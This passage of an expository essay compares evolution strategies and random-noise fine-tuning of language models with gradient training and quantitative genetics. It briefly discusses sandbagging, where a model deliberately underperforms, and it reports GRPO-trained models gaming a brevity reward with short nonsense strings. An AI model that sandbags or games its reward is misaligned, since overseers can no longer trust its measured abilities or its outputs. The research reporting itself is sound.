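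The other test is much weaker. The team compared the directions of the selected copies' noise using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and found them no more similar than those of any other noise. But the useful part of the noise could be far too small for this test to detect. If every selected copy had moved two noise scales along the same useful direction, with the rest of its noise random, the typical cosine between two copies would be 4/n, where n is the number of parameters. For 7 billion parameters, that is less than one billionth.

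### A constant push

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) suggest a different reason why noise sometimes works. They think a model often needs only a push in the right direction to use an ability it already has.

Their evidence starts with LoRA fine-tuning. As a model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which the next layer uses. Fine-tuning changes the hidden states, and the team split that change into two parts:

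change for input x = average change over all inputs + remainder for x.

Across 17 tasks and 18 models, keeping only the average part preserved 85% of LoRA's gain. Removing the average part still preserved 61%, so it is usually enough but not always necessary.

The team then trained a constant shift directly, adding the same list of numbers to a layer's hidden state for every input. With one such list per layer, average accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the lists had about 40,000 numbers to train, instead of LoRA's 9.2 million.

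If one shift is enough to trigger a behaviour, random noise might produce a similar one by chance. How similar it has to be depends on the task. To measure the width of the region that triggers each behaviour, Gröger and colleagues scaled and rotated their trained shifts until they lost half the gain. They then made 300 noisy copies of each model at several noise scales, kept the 20 best, and retested those on new questions. They counted a copy as an expert if it still beat the original by at least 10 points and wrote fluently.

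They did this for nine behaviours, such as answering in French or repeating the input. By adding noise, they found no experts in the quarter of model and behaviour combinations with the narrowest regions, and some in 17% of the quarter with the widest. The pattern fits their account, but it rests on only 12 successes among 162 combinations. On GSM8K, they found experts in 12 of the 18 models, though in ten models at most 3% of the retested copies qualified as experts.

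The GSM8K expert copies and the trained shift changed the hidden states in related directions, but the median cosine between the changes was only 0.23. Gröger and colleagues' claim that the experts arrive at the same state as a model with a trained shift is therefore too strong.

### New abilities or existing ones?

Gan and Isola think noise is unlikely to improve a model merely by undoing sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability, either deliberately or because it was trained to. RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose public training records show no intentional sandbagging. But a model can still have unused abilities even if nobody suppressed them.

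Gröger and colleagues tested whether a constant shift can do more than bring out such abilities. They gave models lists of made-up words and rules for choosing one of three answers, for example by the first letter or the number of vowels. Before any training, they checked whether a simple linear formula could recover the right answer from the model's hidden states. In all 24 combinations of rule and model, a shift learned the rule only if the formula could already do this. The formula could not recover the answer for the vowel-counting rule, and the shifts stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing. A larger version of LoRA reached 52% and 55% in the two models where the team tried it, so it did more than bring out an existing ability.

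Still, the success of a constant shift doesn't prove that the original model already contained everything the task required. With constant shifts, models also learned, with an average accuracy of 86%, an arbitrary table pairing words with answers that the original models couldn't have known. Gröger and colleagues accept that the table was new, but say that the model already had the ability to use one.

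The abilities a shift can bring out also depend on how far pre-training has gone. The team took an early version of OLMo-2-7B, trained on 9 billion tokens of text, and tried to make it answer in 42 writing systems. LoRA worked for at least 40 of them, but a constant shift worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens of training, the shift worked for 38 to 41.

Random noise has much less room than a trained shift to store anything new. The noise is the same whatever the task, so all the information about the task comes from the choice of which copies to keep. Choosing one copy out of 5,000 supplies at most

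log<sub>2</sub> 5,000 ≈ 12 bits,

and choosing 50 supplies at most about 400 bits, the equivalent of 50 characters of plain text. That is too little for a large table of facts or a long unfamiliar procedure. It may be enough to fix an answer format, or to make a model favour one method it knows over another.

So almost everything a selected copy can do must come from pre-training, even if the original model seldom or never did it. For example, in the rerun with Gan and Isola's code, the smallest Qwen2.5 model solved 0.3% of Countdown problems by itself and 12.6% with RandOpt. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition.

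The same arithmetic may explain why Gan and Isola's gains levelled off as they added more copies. Choosing the best from twice as many copies adds only one bit of information. Each new round of noise and selection can add more.

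## How does evolutionary search compare with following the gradient?

RandOpt makes one batch of noisy copies of a model and stops. Evolution strategies (ES) also make noisy copies, but then move the model by a score-weighted average of the noise and repeat. ES never calculates a gradient, but its average move is in a direction that increases the score. The same mathematics describes natural selection.

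### Estimating a slope from noise

Let R(θ) be the score of a model with parameters θ. Let ε be a list of random numbers from a standard bell curve, one for each parameter, and let σ be the noise scale. ES climbs a smoothed version of the score, which is the average score of the noisy copies:

J(θ) = average of R(θ + σε).

The copies form a cloud of points x = θ + σε centred on θ. The density of the cloud at x is

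p(x) ∝ e<sup>−|x − θ|²/2σ²</sup>,

and J is the average of R(x) weighted by this density. If we move θ slightly, the score at each point x stays the same and only the density changes. The derivative of p(x) with respect to θ is p(x) × (x − θ)/σ², which equals p(x) × ε/σ. Therefore

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) × average of εR(θ + σε).

So if we weight each noise vector by the score it produced and average the results, the average points, in expectation, along the gradient of the smoothed score. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form of this derivation, which doesn't require differentiating R itself.

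ES can therefore use scores that change in jumps. Suppose a model answers a question correctly only if a certain parameter is at least 1, and the parameter is now 0. The slope of the score is zero, so gradient descent doesn't change the parameter. With a noise scale of 1, about 16% of the copies that ES makes answer correctly. Those copies all have positive noise in that parameter, so the average of noise times score, εR, is 0.24 and ES raises the parameter.

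In practice, a computer makes N copies and converts their scores to z-scores, Z, by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation. It then moves the model by

Δθ = (α/N) × Σ Z<sub>i</sub>ε<sub>i</sub>, summed over the copies,

where α sets the step size. Subtracting the average leaves the expected direction unchanged, because the noise itself averages zero.

Climbing J is slightly different from climbing R. If Q is the downward curvature of the score, then for small noise

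J(θ) ≈ R(θ) − ½σ² Tr(Q).

ES therefore prefers places where noise does little damage, much as van Nimwegen's simulated populations gathered where most mutants survived.

### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders have long predicted the results of selection with a short formula. If S is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population, and h² is the share of the variation that offspring reliably inherit, then

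response = h² × S.

If a crop averages 100 cm in height, the breeder keeps plants that average 110 cm, and h² is 0.4, the next generation should average 104 cm.

Natural selection also has an S. Let z be an organism's trait, z̄ the population average, and w the organism's fitness divided by average fitness. Then S is the average of w(z − z̄), which is a score-weighted average of deviations, just as in ES. If the trait follows a bell curve with variance P, the derivation for ES gives

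S = P × β,

where β, the selection gradient, is the slope of the logarithm of average fitness. The inherited share h² is G/P, where G is the genetic variance, so P cancels and the response is Gβ. *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* sets out these forms of the equation and the version for several traits,

Δz̄ = Gβ.

Here G is a table of the genetic variance of each trait and the genetic covariance of each pair of traits. Traits covary when, for example, genes that lengthen the legs also tend to lengthen the neck.

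The table shows how a population responds to selection in different directions when two traits each have a genetic variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The last two columns use measures from *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, a study of wild red deer.

| Selection on traits 1 and 2 | Response | Angle between selection and response | Progress in the selected direction, per unit of selection |
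|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.8) | 39° | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1.8, 1.8) | 0° | 1.8 |
| (1, −1) | (0.2, −0.2) | 0° | 0.2 |

In the first row, trait 2 rises even though selection does not act on it. The population can raise both traits nine times as fast as it can raise one and lower the other, because it contains far more variation in which the traits increase or decrease together. A population with no genetic variation in some direction can't move that way, however strong the selection.

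*Direct From Darwin* (2026) calls this equation "literally gradient ascent". That description is fair if gradient ascent includes methods that reshape the gradient before following it. The equation also holds only under simplifying conditions. One is that an organism's fitness doesn't depend on how common its type is. When it does, selection can lower average fitness.

*Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (Ridenhour, 2026) shows that too much genetic variation can make a population overshoot a fitness peak. With one trait, genetic variance G and a peak of curvature h, each generation multiplies the population's distance from the peak by 1 − Gh. Gradient descent follows the same formula, with the step size in place of G. If Gh is above 2, the population ends each generation further from the peak than it started. In one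 of the paper's calculated examples, a population near the higher of two peaks jumps across the valley and settles on the lower one.

Overshooting can't happen in the most common textbook model, where fitness falls away from the peak in a bell curve of width ω. The curvature h is then 1/(ω² + P), and since G is only part of P, Gh is always below 1.

### Populations, recombination and backpropagation

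ES throws away its copies after every round and draws new ones around a single centre. A natural population keeps its survivors, so selection changes its spread as well as its average. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, work this out for bell-curve populations near a peak. After an amount of selection t, in a direction where fitness has curvature C,

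1/new variance = 1/old variance + tC.

If the variance starts at 1 and t is 1, the variance stays at 1 in a flat direction but falls to 0.2 where the curvature is 4. So the population becomes narrow in sharply curved directions, where long moves are risky, and stays wide in gently curved ones. Under strong selection, the population's average moves much as it would in Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature.

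Basic ES uses the same noise in every direction, so it gains no such information. An older method, CMA-ES, adapts the shape of its noise, but it has to store a covariance for every pair of parameters, which is about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> numbers for a billion parameters.

Recombination can preserve the useful shape of a population without storing it. Suppose good solutions lie along a narrow diagonal ridge. A random mutation will probably step off the ridge. Otwinowski and LaMont instead make a new solution from two existing ones, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>:

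new solution = population average + (x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)/√2.

If the population lies along the ridge, most of the differences between its members do too, and the new solutions have the same spread as the old ones. Sexual reproduction in real organisms does this less well, because mixing genes breaks up combinations of genes that work only together.

Gradient methods use backpropagation, in which the computer runs the network, keeps the intermediate results, and works backwards through them to find how much a change in each parameter would change the loss. One pass gives a slope for every parameter, or billions of numbers, while an ES round with 30 copies gives 30 scores. But ES needs less memory, because the computer can recreate each copy's noise from a single number, the random seed.

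So an exact gradient is far more informative than ES, which is useful when no such gradient is available. Sarkar and colleagues used ES to train a small language model that calculated only with whole numbers, with up to 1,048,576 noisy copies per step. It predicted text slightly better than a transformer trained by backpropagation, with a loss of 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58. But the networks had different designs, and the transformer was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, which usually works poorly for transformers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ES is the better way to train a language model from scratch.

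### A limit on what evolution can learn

Both kinds of search need a slope to follow. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant turned this into a formal limit in *Evolvability* (2009). He asked which tasks evolution can manage in a reasonable time. Other researchers compare evolution with learning differently. *Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025), for example, builds on the fact that the equation for how selection changes the frequencies of types has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs.

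In his framework, an organism computes a function that gives an action for each set of circumstances, and an ideal function gives the best action for each. An organism's performance is how often it agrees with the ideal, minus how often it disagrees. Mutation produces a limited number of variants in each generation. Selection among them depends only on their performance, as estimated from a limited number of experiences.

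Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if evolution almost always gets close to the ideal function, no matter which function in the class is the ideal. The population size and the number of generations may grow only polynomially with the number of inputs, so 2<sup>n</sup> generations for n inputs would be too many.

He proved that any evolvable class is also learnable by an algorithm that is given only averages over many examples. This rules out some tasks that are easy for other learners. Suppose an organism has 50 inputs, each 0 or 1, and should act when an odd number of the inputs in some unknown subset are 1. There are 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>, possible subsets. A function based on the wrong subset gives the right answer for exactly half of all combinations of inputs, even if the subset is wrong by only one member. Selection therefore can't favour organisms that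 are nearly right over those that are far from right.

A learner that sees individual examples can solve the same problem with algebra. Each example gives one equation about which inputs belong to the subset, and slightly more than 50 random examples are usually enough.

Gradient descent is not much better than evolution here. Its gradient is normally an average over many examples too, and Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah showed in 2017 that for such problems this average contains almost no information about the subset. Valiant's limit therefore distinguishes evolution from algebra more than from gradient descent. It also concerns guarantees for a whole class of tasks, so we can't use it to determine whether evolution could have produced a particular organ.

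### Thirty copies of a language model

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried ES on large language models with billions of parameters, using 30 copies of the model per step. Earlier projects had used 10,000 or more copies per step for networks with only a few million parameters. Larger models seemed to need far more, so for years ES looked unsuitable for them.

They changed every parameter in models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives percentage accuracy on Countdown. PPO and GRPO are the reinforcement learning methods from Gan and Isola's comparison, and the GRPO column is for groups of 30 answers.

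| Model | Original | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES scored highest on all seven models with a single set of settings, even though the team tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model. All methods used the same number of training answers. But the size of the lead depends on how well the other methods are implemented and tuned. In Gan and Isola's comparison, PPO reached 35.3% on the same 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 20.1% in the ES study.

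Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for short answers. Without a penalty for straying from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense, which earned high rewards. ES did not do this in their runs, even without the penalty. They think this is because ES rewards a whole neighbourhood of parameters, and a trick that works at one point often fails when noise moves the parameters slightly. This explanation follows from the smoothed score, but they didn't test whether nonsense solutions have worse neighbours.

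Thirty copies may not be necessary. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, used two pairs of copies per step, with opposite noise in each pair. Training collapsed with z-scores, because the z-scores of two numbers don't depend on the size of the gap between them, so a meaningless difference causes a full-sized step. Using the raw differences prevented the collapse in all six combinations of model and task, and accuracy rose in five. In the sixth, the smallest model was too weak at school maths to improve.

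### Every copy worse, the average better

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that ES can improve a model even when none of the altered copies score better than the parent. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, with 30 copies per step, and also scored the unaltered parent. Many copies beat the parent at first. Partway through training, this number fell to about zero and mostly stayed there, yet the parent kept improving.

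For example, suppose the parent scores 70. Noise lowers every copy's score by about 5 points, because the score curves downward around the parent. This drop is nearly the same for all the copies, since random noise in billions of dimensions always has almost the same length and spreads over many curved directions. The slope adds or subtracts a point or two, depending on whether the copy's noise points slightly uphill or downhill. All the copies score worse than the parent, between about 63 and 67, but their z-scores still separate those that moved uphill, at 67, from those that moved downhill, at 63.

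The update is also much shorter than the noise in any copy, which has a length of about σ√n for n parameters. In comparison,

length of the update ≈ α√(n/N).

With the team's settings of σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 and N = 30, the noise in a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model has a length of about 84, and the update has a length of about 7.6. The loss from curvature is proportional to the square of the length, so it falls by a factor of 120, from 5 points for a copy to 0.04 for the update. If the slope adds 1 point to a typical uphill copy's score, and the copies' scores differ only because of the slope, the update gains about 0.5 points from the slope, and the parent improves by nearly half a point overall.

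Most of the update is still useless. Its expected movement along the gradient is at most α, while its movement in other directions is about

α√(n/N) = α√(7,000,000,000/30) ≈ 15,000α.

Each useful step comes with irrelevant movement about 15,000 times as long. This ratio falls over many rounds, because useful steps add up if the gradient keeps pointing the same way, while random ones partly cancel. After 500 rounds, the useful movement could be 500 times as long as after one round, but the random movement only about 22 times as long, which lowers the ratio to roughly 700.

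Choosing the best copy discards most of the information. The best of 30 copies typically has noise that points about 2 units uphill and 84,000 units in other directions. Averaging the noise from all 30, weighted by their z-scores, keeps the uphill part and shrinks the rest by √30, or about 5.5. A step of the same total length along the average therefore goes about 2.7 times as far uphill, assuming that the scores reflect only the slope. The full-sized best copy would also be worse than the parent. Dailey and colleagues instead tried moving the model a short distance towards the best copy, which improved it, but clearly less than ES did.

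Smaller noise would produce some copies better than the parent, but it made training slower. On a fine scale, a model's score jumps up and down as individual answers change from right to wrong, which hides the slope. Dailey and colleagues estimate that

expected uphill movement = α|g| / √(|g|² + ½σ² Tr(Q²) + s²/σ²),

where |g| is the steepness of the slope and s is the size of these random jumps. The term s²/σ² is large when the noise is too small. When the noise is too large, the curvature term dominates, because differences in curvature between the copies hide the slope. The best noise scale lies in between, and there the copies are often all worse than the parent.

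The team supported this account by testing the same 300 noise directions at several lengths. Directions that did relatively well at a short length also tended to do so at longer ones, even where every copy was worse than the parent. The effect was clearest when each round used the same 800 training problems, because scores are noisier with fewer problems.

Dailey and colleagues call this a paradigm shift, which seems too strong. In their own model, ES estimates a gradient very badly, but well enough to work. Their finding does change the significance of Gan and Isola's thickets, though. Because ES doesn't need improved copies nearby, its success is not evidence that such copies are common.

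Something similar is common in sexual populations. If many traits each have a best value near the population average, nearly every individual will be some distance from the best value in at least one trait, and so less fit than an imaginary individual with exactly average traits. Selection can still move the average. An asexual lineage can't take advantage of this because it can't combine the differences between its members. If all its mutants are worse than the parent, the parent's type persists.

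### Drift and forgetting

If almost all of the movement is irrelevant to the task, ES should end up somewhere quite different from gradient-based training. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared ES with GRPO on a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. The tasks were Countdown, maths, chemistry, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. When they trained a separate model on each task, the percentage accuracies were similar:

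| Task | Original | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Maths | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

They then trained one model on all four tasks in turn, with 100 ES steps for each. After the first task, ES had moved the parameters 87 times as far as GRPO had.

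A random walk predicts this distance almost exactly. If the score had no effect at all on the direction, then after T steps

distance² ≈ α²Tn / N.

With α = 0.00075, T = 100, n = 4 billion and N = 30, distance² is 7,500 and the distance is about 87.

| Tasks trained | Random-walk prediction | ES, measured | GRPO, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
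| 3 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The prediction uses a rounded number of parameters, which makes the match look a little closer than it is. A more careful fit put the effective number of freely drifting dimensions at 96% of the total for this model and 102% for a Llama model. All of the learning occurs in a deviation from the prediction that is too small to see in the table.

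Hoy and colleagues also tested models at three points along the straight line between the ES and GRPO solutions, and accuracy didn't collapse at any of them. Both methods started from the same pre-trained model and apparently stayed in its basin, whereas the networks in Garipov's experiments started from different random parameters and had a high barrier between them.

This is close to neutral drift in biology. For a trait that has no effect on fitness, Russell Lande's 1976 formula gives the expected squared change in its average after t generations as

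Gt / N<sub>e</sub>,

where N<sub>e</sub> is the effective population size. For one parameter, the ES formula is α²T/N, so a squared step size takes the place of the genetic variance. In both cases drift grows with time and shrinks as the population grows. Hoy and colleagues point to work that found similar random-walk behaviour in the evolution of influenza.

But a direction that is neutral for one task may matter for another, like a gene that *E. coli* needs only during starvation. ES can't protect an ability that its current score doesn't measure. After all four tasks, the ES model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen 3.7 points, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's accuracy had risen 0.8 points.

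The total drift may explain the loss. Adding random noise once, with a scale of about 0.0027, would move a model with 4 billion parameters the same distance, 173. In Chen and colleagues' tests of a different Qwen model, some scores had begun to fall by the time the noise scale reached 0.003. Hoy and colleagues also found that moving along the ES direction harmed performance on other tests in much the same way as moving in a random direction.

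However, ES did better than GRPO in some comparisons. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points while GRPO lost 1.3. IFEval has only about 540 prompts, so the gain is about a dozen prompts and could be luck. After training on Countdown alone, ES also changed the model's answers on that task less than GRPO did, which agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding that ES strayed less from the original model when learning to be brief. The greater side effects of ES appeared over a series of tasks.

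Small networks have given the opposite result. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) trained networks with a few hundred to more than a million parameters on changing tasks, such as balancing a pole or controlling a simulated robot. Evolution strategies (ES) gave the best balance between learning new tasks and remembering old ones, by a statistically significant margin, in 8 of 18 settings, and no reinforcement learning method did so in any. The random changes in ES had moved the networks into regions of parameter space where most nearby networks could still do the task, and these regions often overlapped for successive tasks.

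They also tried a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates its best networks instead of averaging. It learned new tasks best but forgot more than ES, probably because its members were more spread out and one of them could take over when the task changed.

These findings may not conflict with Hoy and colleagues' results. Their small networks had no broad knowledge from pre-training to lose, and the study measured forgetting only on tasks the networks had trained on. In half of the experiments, two tasks alternated, so selection repeatedly restored the old ability. A language model trained on four tasks, one after another, is not selected again on the earlier ones. Larger populations or smaller steps would reduce its drift, but quadrupling the population only halves the distance it drifts.

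### Two ways to draw a skull

Networks that do the same thing can also differ in how they respond to the next change. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied small networks that draw pictures by taking each pixel's position and giving its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose pictures they liked and the site mutated the networks behind them. The team used gradient descent to train others to draw the same pictures.

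In the evolved network for a skull, changing some single weights altered a meaningful feature, such as how far the mouth opened, and left the rest of the skull intact. In the network trained by gradient descent to draw the same skull, similar changes tended to distort the picture without any clear pattern. The two networks produced practically the same picture, but random changes to the evolved one had much more orderly effects. Similarly, two RNA sequences can fold into the same shape but differ in which other shapes they can easily mutate into.

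The comparison covers only three pictures, a skull, a butterfly and an apple, so it can't establish a general difference between evolution and gradient descent. The two searches also differed in ways other than their use of gradients. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew by mutation, and people chose pictures at every stage without aiming for a skull, whereas gradient descent had the finished picture as its target from the start.

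Earlier work suggests that these other differences matter. Woolley and Stanley reported in 2011 that when they made a Picbreeder picture the fixed target of an evolutionary search, the search usually failed to reproduce it, and the networks it produced were less well organised than the originals. The skull network's organisation may therefore come from the series of pictures that Picbreeder's visitors chose along the way, and a gradient method trained on a similar series, one picture after another, might acquire some of it too.
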